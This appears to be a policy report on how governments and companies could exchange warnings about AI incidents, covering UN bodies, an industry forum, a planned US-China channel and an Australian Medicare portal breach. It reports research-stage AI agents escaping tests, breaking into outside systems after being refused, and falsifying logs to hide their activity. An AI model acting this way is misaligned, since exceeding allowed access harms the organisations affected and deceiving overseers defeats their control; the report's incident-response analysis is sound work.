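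The panel presented its report in early July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. Its next annual report is due in May 2027. It can publish shorter briefs in between, but the planned ones cover the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. A government that relied on the panel could therefore wait ten months for an assessment of the incident.

The report was meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. This mandate could cover discussion of past incidents, but it creates no duty to report them.

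All 193 UN member states could take part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries. One co-chair had announced 170 on the opening day, according to Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026). The United States sent working-level officials, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

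The session's co-chairs produced a non-binding summary of where views seemed to be converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says that the co-chairs saw four points of convergence. One was that AI's benefits depend on countries building their own capacity as well as gaining access to the technology. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.

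These were mainly governments' priorities. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building matters for safety because a state that cannot interpret a technical warning gains little from receiving it, so exchanging information also requires training and institutions. But these take years to build, and the Dialogue agreed on no measures for sharing information in the meantime.

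The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* announces a second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third. Experts at the forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN would make much substantive progress unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

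China is also building its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western country signed, and some experts at the same forum thought the agreement was more about appearances than clear commitments. A Chinese ministry published a cooperation plan at the same conference, with security governance as one of its eight areas. If the new organisation ever collects incident reports, Western governments will be outside it, much as China is outside the network of institutes.

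### The agreement between companies

The information most relevant to a warning moves through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose exchanges no government can see. In March 2025 its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three categories of information to share. Vulnerabilities include ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Threats include signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. The categories apply even if nothing has gone wrong and the model is not on the market,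 so they cover research-stage risks better than almost any law.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. They have also used the shared information to write guidance on cyber and biological risks. Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot verify the results.

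It is less clear how the agreement handles a model that escapes from a test and attacks another organisation. The incident would reveal a capability of concern, so a member could share it. But the published categories do not mention such events, and the Forum has published no deadline for sharing anything. OpenAI's public announcement, which governments could also read, prompted Anthropic to review its old tests. This does not show that the private channel failed, because the announcement came very soon after OpenAI's discovery.

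Recipients may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their evaluations and safeguards. The list does not include warning a government. If Google learned through the Forum that a rival's model could break into hospital networks, Google could fix its own products but might need the rival's consent to tell a health ministry. The rival could still warn the ministry.

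In May 2026 the Forum was working to include other frontier developers and exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". Its director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June that many developers already had voluntary channels to the US government (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He wanted Congress to strengthen those channels before creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they give an agency could become public.

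That would help the home state but do little for Kenya or Brazil unless Washington passed the information on. The Forum's general advice widens the gap by recommending voluntary sharing for near misses and early signals, and mandatory reports only for events above a clear threshold. There is a good case for keeping minor reports out of the mandatory system, but if the main voluntary channel admits only companies, information about near misses will stay with companies.

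A newer proposal would admit more organisations. On 4 August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, convened by the chipmaker NVIDIA, published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine describes a draft that includes confidential reports of near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and governance that no single company can control. Urgent warnings need prompt notice, which the Forum's published terms do not promise. But the draft was only the start of a consultation, and the exchange it proposed would also be within industry. A government might receive a warning through it only if one of its agencies was the affected organisation.

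### Where an urgent warning could go

A Canadian case shows how little these channels help someone with a specific warning to deliver. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that AI agents apparently tried to hack into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026, and failed. The research lab Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September. The attempts resembled activity that Transluce had already traced to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them to those agents.

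Canada belongs to the OECD, the G7 and the network of institutes, but it learned of the attempts from Transluce, a private lab, nearly four months after the second one. Part of that delay was probably the time it took anyone to notice, which no channel could have shortened. But once Transluce had made its finding, none of these bodies offered a better way to report it than going straight to the government.

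The network of institutes would be the easiest to adapt. It has only ten members, their staff understand test results, and they have worked together since 2024. The members would need a list of people to call at any hour, a rule on who else may read a message, and an agreement that certain events, such as a model under test reaching someone else's system, justify a call. They would also need links to their national cybersecurity agencies, because an institute that tests models cannot usually repair a government website. The difficulty is more political than technical, since the members have just narrowed the network's purpose to measurement.

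Even then, China and most other states would be outside. The UN includes them, but a message to all 193 member states about an unfixed flaw would also reach those that might exploit it. A global channel would therefore have to let the sender choose the recipients, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue has a way to do that. For now, a government that learns of an urgent danger has to contact the affected state directly.

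## Direct channels between governments

A direct warning needs only two governments that are willing to talk and know whom to call. In September 2026 the United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It appears to be the first that two governments have planned specifically for such incidents, but as of December neither had said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer. Pairs of AI safety institutes, cyber emergency teams and intelligence services already exchange sensitive information routinely, and these less public contacts matter more to most governments than the US-China channel.

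### The US-China agreement

President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later proposed an incident channel to Chinese officials, in a discussion in Manhattan on 20 September that left out chip export controls. The channel would cover incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

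The United States and China announced the outcome of Xi's visit to Washington separately, the White House in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Their wording on AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same. Both texts include a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

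The US fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean AI in general. Read literally, "super intelligence" might exclude an ordinary AI agent that hacks a hospital, so any operating rules should state that the two terms mean the same thing. The texts also differ on the timing of the next exchange, which is "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

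The similarities between the two texts are more of a problem. Neither defines an incident, sets a deadline or names an office. The original proposal's limit to national security is gone, which makes the channel wider but vaguer. Both texts reserve the channel for incidents and leave "risks" to the dialogue. If officials read "incident" as the OECD does, a finding that an unreleased model can break out of its test environment would have to wait for the next round of talks.

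Trump had already set limits on what he would share. Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him on the day after the summit saying about the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up." He was talking about technology rather than warnings, but a useful warning about a new model can reveal some of what the model can do.

### From Bessent's speech to the Shenzhen meeting

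In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would address research-stage risks more directly than any other part of the arrangement, although it would cover testing methods, not results. The channel itself was for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, which makes the home state responsible for warning the other.

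VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the channel was not yet operational and that the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent expected them to use the summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.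 Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The leaders discussed AI in November, as both texts had promised in some form. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials also held one. Neither government appears to have named a trigger, a contact point or staff for the incident channel. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

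### What the channel needs

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither has a suitable one, because the United States has no general federal duty to report such incidents and China's cybersecurity rules focus on harm to networks in China. If an AI agent from a company in one country broke into a utility in the other, the company's own government might well learn of it from the other government.

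The two sides then have to agree on a trigger. Triolo proposes one that applies when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects them to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. Most of the break-ins of 2026 would have met Triolo's trigger if the target had been in the other country, but few or none would have met Chan's, because they did so little damage. Triolo's trigger is better for a warning because it applies while there is still time to prevent the damage.

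Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. Her first category would explicitly cover research-stage risks. But unless the two governments limit it to behaviour that could affect the other country, it would also cover every odd laboratory result, and neither would agree to report those.

Triolo thinks technical staff would be needed, either in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. It is not obvious which institutions either government should choose. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led earlier AI talks for the United States, while China's science ministry and internet regulator were among the supporting agencies. The new channel came out of talks between Bessent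 and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who mainly handle economic policy. Their offices can get a message to a president quickly, but someone else will have to judge from server logs whether an intruder was an AI agent or a human.

Triolo also thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The affected state has such information to protect too, because a detailed account of how it detected an intruder would help the next one avoid detection. Each government therefore needs to know, before it sends anything, which agencies on the other side will read the message and what they are allowed to do with it. Rivals will find it hard to verify each other's promises about this, so the safest messages will contain little that would be damaging if the other side's intelligence service read it.

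### An agent in the other country's power grid

The US-China channel most needs to handle incidents in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how either government would then assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

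In a hypothetical case, an American developer is testing an AI agent. The agent gets out through a leak in the test environment and uses a stolen password to enter the network that controls several substations of a power company in Guangdong. The company's engineers find the intrusion while the power is still on and see that the traffic comes from a cloud provider in the United States. The Chinese authorities don't know about the test or the leak. To them, the intrusion looks like preparation for sabotage, which American agencies have accused Chinese hackers of for years.

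China first has to find out what the intruder can do and whether it is still inside. Its investigators can then look for signs of an AI agent, such as thousands of attempts at machine speed or a long detour to get something worthless to a spy. These signs may identify the tool but not who ordered its use, because a military could run the same agent. China would then have to send Washington a question that includes details it can search for, namely times, network addresses and the accounts the intruder used. China could leave out how it found them.

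US officials have to find the developer. Because there is no federal reporting duty, they might have to call each company and rely on its goodwill. The developer itself may not know that its system was involved. OpenAI, for example, took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to connect its own agents to it. A week is a long time to leave a suspected attack on a power grid unexplained, so Washington should reply at once that it has received the question and is looking into it.

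Once it has found the developer, the US government can ask for the agent's instructions, the test's configuration and the name of whoever started the run. Logs from inside the test are weak evidence on their own. The agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. Records that the agent could not have altered, such as the cloud provider's traffic data, would be more convincing.

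The hardest thing to show is that no American agency asked for the run. A company's records can't prove this, and Beijing has no reason to take Washington's word for it. An accident would be more believable if the same agent had attacked a bakery in Ohio in the same hour, or if its actions in Guangdong matched the goal of a known test. The best evidence would be a warning sent by the United States before China noticed anything, since a government that had ordered a secret intrusion would be unlikely to announce it. This is another reason to report early.

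Both sides also need to know that the activity has stopped. The developer can shut down the run and list any programs the agent left behind. The Chinese company can check for itself that the traffic has ended and the programs are gone, so this part of the exchange requires almost no trust.

Even a well-run channel could not settle the matter completely, because a government caught in a real operation could use it to claim a laboratory accident, and the other side would know this. The channel can still give both governments a reason to hold off retaliation while they check the facts. It would help less with incidents involving open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country ran a downloaded Chinese model against an American utility, the Chinese developer would have no logs of the attack, and the Chinese government might really know nothing about it. Bessent has complained of "dangerous"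 Chinese models in cyberattacks, so the United States is likely to raise such cases.

### Is the channel more than a symbol?

Sceptics consider the channel symbolic until the two governments write its rules. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. After two months of diplomacy, the governments have given no public answer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows.

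Others think it sensible to start modestly. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan proposes "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including discussion of what is already public, before any detailed rules on disclosure. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, suggests technical exchanges on how to build test environments that actually contain a model. Neither proposal requires anyone to reveal a secret model. Under selective sharing, however, each government can leave out the incident that the other needs to hear about. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want a habit of talking to exist before an emergency, and discussing Chan's public cases would be an easy way to form one.

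The history of crisis lines gives the optimists some support. The line between Washington and Moscow began as a teletype link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, but the two governments did not agree until 1971 on which nuclear accidents they would report to each other immediately.

China's record with the United States is less encouraging. In 2015 the two governments agreed to answer each other's requests about malicious cyber activity promptly, and planned a hotline for problems with those requests. They held several rounds of talks, but the arrangement lapsed within a few years as relations worsened. A direct line also works only if both sides answer it during a crisis, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

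The sceptics are therefore right about the present position, and the 2015 arrangement seems a closer precedent than the one with Moscow. But the next steps would take little effort. Each side could name an office and exchange a test message every month without first agreeing on what counts as an incident. If they have not done that by the middle of 2027, it will be hard to blame the delay on the channel being new.

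ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communications. An AI agent in a power grid could be a matter for both the military line and the AI channel, so the two governments should decide in advance which to use first.

### The quieter channels

No other government has access to the US-China channel. Most states would have to rely on contacts that officials built for other purposes.

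| Channel | What it can carry | Research-stage risks? | States it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | Whatever the two governments choose to send | Unclear | All others |
| Agreements between pairs of AI safety institutes | Test methods; results on unreleased models, subject to the developer's terms | Yes, the best of the four | Most states, including China |
| National cyber emergency teams | Network addresses, stolen credentials, software flaws, signs of an intrusion | Mostly once a model reaches an outside system | Few formally, but small teams can do less with a warning |
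| Five Eyes intelligence partnership | Secret evidence, such as who is behind an attack or a theft of model weights | Yes, if an agency learns of them | All but five |

### Agreements between pairs of institutes

The most important of these agreements is the memorandum of understanding that Britain and the United States signed in April 2024. The two countries planned to build common tests, exchange staff and share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. The memorandum is a political commitment, so it does not legally require either country's AI safety institute to share its findings. Britain has since made cooperation agreements on AI safety with other countries, including Canada and Singapore.

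The two institutes have already shared results on unreleased models. In 2024 they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They examined Claude's biological and cyber abilities, its skill at software development and the strength of its safeguards, and published their findings about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. During the tests, the two governments therefore had information about a frontier model that no other government had.

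They could do this because the developers had given them access. In August 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release. It planned to give the companies feedback together with its British partner. The companies' terms probably limit who may see the results. If the British institute found that an unreleased model could disable hospital networks, it might need the developer's consent before telling Canada, unless its agreement contained an exception for urgent danger. An institute negotiating access should ask for that exception before the first test.

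In July 2026, two institutes with this kind of relationship could have passed on the warning that the British testers lacked, but only if Anthropic had told the American institute about its break-ins. A state without an institute, such as Brazil, would not have received the warning through this channel.

### Cyber emergency teams

Nearly every country with a sizeable digital economy has a national cyber emergency team that helps contain attacks on the country's networks. These teams exchange warnings every day, directly and through bodies such as the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, whose members come from more than 100 countries. In the EU, the NIS2 directive provides for a network of the member states' teams. China's national team belongs to an Asia-Pacific group with teams from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which makes the group one of the few existing channels between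 China and American allies.

For the Portuguese hospital, this would be the practical route. The Portuguese team could send its American counterpart the time of the intrusion and the IP address the agent had used. The Americans could trace the address to a cloud provider and ask the provider whose software had used it. Nobody in Lisbon would need to know that an AI system was involved or decide whether the outage met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

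Treating every case as an ordinary intrusion also limits what the teams can pass on. They can warn others about a software flaw that an agent has exploited, even if it did so inside its developer's laboratory, but they have no standard way to describe a model that hides forbidden actions from its monitors, and no patch to recommend. They also depend heavily on somebody noticing an incident. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed its models, so their national teams had nothing to send.

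A government that doesn't know whom to contact in another country can use the UN's directory of cyber contact points, which opened in 2024. More than 100 states have named diplomatic or technical contacts in it. The directory is for security incidents involving information technology, a category broad enough to cover an escaped AI agent. Using it would be quicker than looking for the right AI office abroad, but the sender would still have to explain why a strange laboratory result concerned a cyber team.

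### Intelligence partnerships

The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, can exchange material that no institute or emergency team could send openly. If an American agency learned that a foreign service had stolen the weights of an unreleased model, it could tell its four partners how it knew. Such intelligence might also help answer the hardest question in the Guangdong case, whether a government had ordered the intrusion, though China would not see it.

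The cybersecurity agencies of all five countries already work together on AI, and in April 2024 they issued joint advice on deploying AI systems securely. That advice was public, but the partnership's secret reports are poorly suited to warnings because, by long custom, a recipient needs the originating agency's permission to pass them to anyone else. An analyst in Canberra who reads that a model can break into hospital networks may therefore be unable to tell a hospital. Agencies get around this restriction by writing a short unclassified version alongside the secret one, and they should do so from the start for AI warnings.

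Membership also reflects old alliances more than present need. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are in the network of AI safety institutes but not the Five Eyes, while the reverse is true of New Zealand. France and Germany have their own intelligence ties with the United States, on terms that outsiders can't easily compare.

The United States also leads a newer group with different members. In mid-November 2026 it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the computer networks that the supply chains depend on. The group could become a channel for warnings about stolen models. It would be less suited to warnings about a model that escaped by itself, and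 it does not include China, Canada or the EU.

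## Writing and protecting a notification: the Australian Medicare case

OpenAI warned Australia about the Medicare breach through a public mailbox and used none of the direct channels between governments. The Australian government considers the damage minor, and much of its anger has been about how late the warning came and where it was sent.

### From the break-in to the prime minister's office

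Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's agent broke in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in California. OpenAI had asked it to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that Services Australia runs mainly for researchers. When the portal refused it certain information, the agent opted to "scale the fence", as Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles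 put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, during the review it began after the attack on Hugging Face, and emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. That is 84 days after 18 June by the calendar, but the June date is Californian and the September date Australian, so the true interval was just under 83 days. A notification should give times in UTC, the international reference time, to avoid this error. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for up to 54 of those days, and it knew for at least 29 days before telling the agency. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the government received no formal notice until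 the email arrived.

Services Australia's security staff found the email during a daily sweep of the mailbox on the afternoon of 11 September, nearly 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The agency reported the matter to the national cyber security centre that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the matter nine days after the email arrived. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has since said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, down from two and a half years. The email went unread for more than three times that 10-hour estimate.

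OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the company's own delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had detected nothing.

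The email was still inaccurate despite the extra four weeks. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of the month the company was saying publicly that the model had accessed them. The error was serious because an intruder with a working password can come back after the agency has fixed the flaw.

The number of affected websites changed too. On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese mentioned three possible cases besides the Medicare portal, and Marles said they looked entirely normal. Days later, OpenAI included all three agencies in its apology for unauthorised access. By the hearing, the number had risen to at least five. First reports are often wrong in this way, which is a reason to number each version of a notification and promise an update.

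### A model still in research

The agent was still in research when it broke in, so a research-stage risk had become an AI incident in another country. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the activity in "internal training and evaluation". CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) calls the model a prototype in training, while ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the agent's task as part of an internal test. It is unclear whether the run was training or evaluation, but no customer was using the agent, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

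The US government does not appear to have passed any information to Australia. The Australian accounts trace the warning to OpenAI's email and mention no message from Washington. It is unclear whether any American agency knew of the breach by then, and OpenAI probably had no duty under federal or Californian law to inform one. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide". Some of those may be American, but the statement was about the German wiki.

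### What Australia has changed

As of December 2026, Australia has made many promises but few legal changes. The prime minister's department ran a rapid review with Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute and the security agencies. On 10 November, Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations, but the government did not publish the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reports would cover cyber incidents involving AI agents and "misaligned behaviour", in which a model does things its developer did not intend. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty yet and sets no start date.

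The plans would cover research as well as public use. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing *The Guardian*, lists six obligations under consideration, including safety controls at every stage of development and prompt notice of incidents. A duty to report misaligned behaviour could apply before any harm occurred, unlike most of the duties in EU and Californian law. But it would have to bind American companies that test their models in America, and that will probably be the hardest part to enforce.

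Head Topics reports that companies are likely to get some protection from penalties if they report in time. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator and is considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by a model. National standards due by the end of the year should settle how companies must notify the government, and legislation may follow in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The Australian Federal Police has not opened an investigation into the breach, because nobody has formally reported a crime.

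### Filling in the OECD form

The OECD's common reporting framework is the closest thing to a standard form for a notification. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal on product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 fill gaps. Seven of the 29 are mandatory: title, description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

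That selection suits a public collection better than a warning. The date, the country, the name of the system and the developer are all optional, but a government would struggle to search its logs without the date or to question the right company without the developer's name. Perset and colleagues let anyone who adapts the form make more items mandatory, and two governments that set up an exchange should make all four mandatory.

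Suppose OpenAI had told an American agency about the breach on 12 August, and the agency wanted to warn Australia the same day. The table sorts the 29 criteria into the OECD's eight groups and fills in the main ones. It treats 12 August as the first day and assumes OpenAI's logs already showed what the agent had done and where.

| Group (number of criteria) | What it asks | Main entries for the Medicare case | Known on the first day? |
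|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title, description, role of the AI system, sender, date, countries, supporting material, system name and version, developer or deployer | Agent opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal; direct cause; 18 June, about 18:00–19:00 UTC; Australia; experimental OpenAI model | Yes |
| Harm details (4) | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, any wrongful use of the system | Incident; harm to property; no sign of access to patient records | Provisionally; the access to credentials came later |
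| People and planet (3) | Who is affected, effects on human rights, OECD principles concerned | Government; no known effect on rights; digital security | Yes |
| Economic context (4) | Industry, business function, critical functions, breadth of deployment | Public administration; research and development; government operations; not deployed | Yes |
| Data and input (1) | Any link to the training data | None known | No, this needs an investigation |
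| AI model (3) | Any link to the model, usage rights, interaction of several systems | Model worked around refusals; unreleased; no other system known | Partly |
| Task and output (2) | Task, degree of autonomy | Finding statistics online; probably high autonomy | Yes |
| Other information (3) | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else | Network restrictions and more monitoring; steps for the portal's owner only | OpenAI announced the safeguards later |

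The form has no item for a model's state of development. The closest items are the business function, which can be "research and development"; the breadth of deployment, for which the smallest option is a pilot project; and the usage rights, which can be "research purposes only". An Australian official could not learn from any of these that the agent was an unreleased model in its developer's own tests. "Research and development" could also describe a drug company whose chemists use a chatbot. The sender should therefore state the model's stage of development in the first line of the description.

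The form also has no question about how likely the event is to happen again. In August this was probably the most useful thing for other governments to know, because OpenAI was in the middle of a review that has since led it to notify more than 100 organisations. The sender can partly work around this because the severity item accepts several answers. They can mark the breach as an "incident" and the danger of a repeat as a "serious hazard", and give the reasons in the description.

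The only date on the form is the date of the event. It has no fields for when the developer found out, whether the activity has stopped, who else knows, when the next message will come, or how widely the recipient may share the report. Governments can add all of these without abandoning the OECD form, since Perset and colleagues intend it to complement national forms, not replace them.

### Deciding who may read it

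Cyber emergency teams already mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. The current version, from 2022, has four labels and a stricter variant of one of them.

| Label | Who may see the message | Effect in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The duty officer could not tell the team that runs the portal |
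| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The warning would stop at the first agency |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | The cyber agency could alert Services Australia |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Cyber teams and statistics offices could compare notes |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Any government could publish it |

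The strictest label, which a cautious sender will be tempted to choose, would have kept the warning from the people who could fix the portal, because the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and intelligence agency, does not run Medicare's website. TLP:AMBER would have let the directorate pass the message to Services Australia if that agency counts as one of its clients. The protocol was written with companies and their customers in mind, so a government should specify which agencies it means.

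The labels are a convention with no legal force, and they do not cover how to encrypt or store a message. They also cannot stop a parliament from asking for documents. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia, and the government later tabled its own correspondence about the breach at a senator's request. Anyone who writes to a foreign government should assume that the message may become public within months, and should put any details that would still be dangerous by then in a separate annex.

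### What to leave out

The most dangerous detail in this case was the flaw itself. OpenAI wrote in its email that the model could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. That description helps the portal's technicians, but it could also help an attacker. OpenAI sensibly offered the supporting evidence separately. The OECD form has an item for the steps to reproduce an incident. In a message between governments, the sender should leave that item empty and record who holds the steps.

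Trade secrets are easier to separate from the warning. Services Australia could fix the vulnerability without knowing the unreleased model's name, size or test scores, but a foreign institute testing the same model would need the name. The sender can therefore use an incident reference number instead of the model's name in the main message, and let the developer identify the model to institutes with which it already has an agreement.

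A recipient usually needs to know what kind of personal records an agent reached and how many, but seldom whose they were. The Medicare portal held only aggregate statistics, but even these can identify someone when the group is small, such as the users of a rare skin medicine in one country town. The sender should therefore describe the files rather than attach samples. A European sender must also consider the EU's data protection rules, which restrict transfers of personal data to other countries.

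Classified evidence belongs in a separate document, as with Five Eyes reports. If an intelligence agency had noticed the agent's traffic, the unclassified warning could give the time of the break-in and name the portal without explaining how the agency knew.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

The EU has written limits of this kind into law. If OpenAI had also reported the Medicare breach to the AI Office, as it did with the German wiki, Article 78 of the AI Act would govern what the office could tell Australia. The article has applied since August 2025 and requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The interests it protects include trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, and public and national security. Article 55 extends this protection to information submitted by developers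 of the most powerful general-purpose models.

Article 78(5) allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with the regulatory authorities of countries outside the EU where necessary. They must first have concluded a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement with the country, and the arrangement must guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality. The exchange must also comply with the relevant international and trade agreements.

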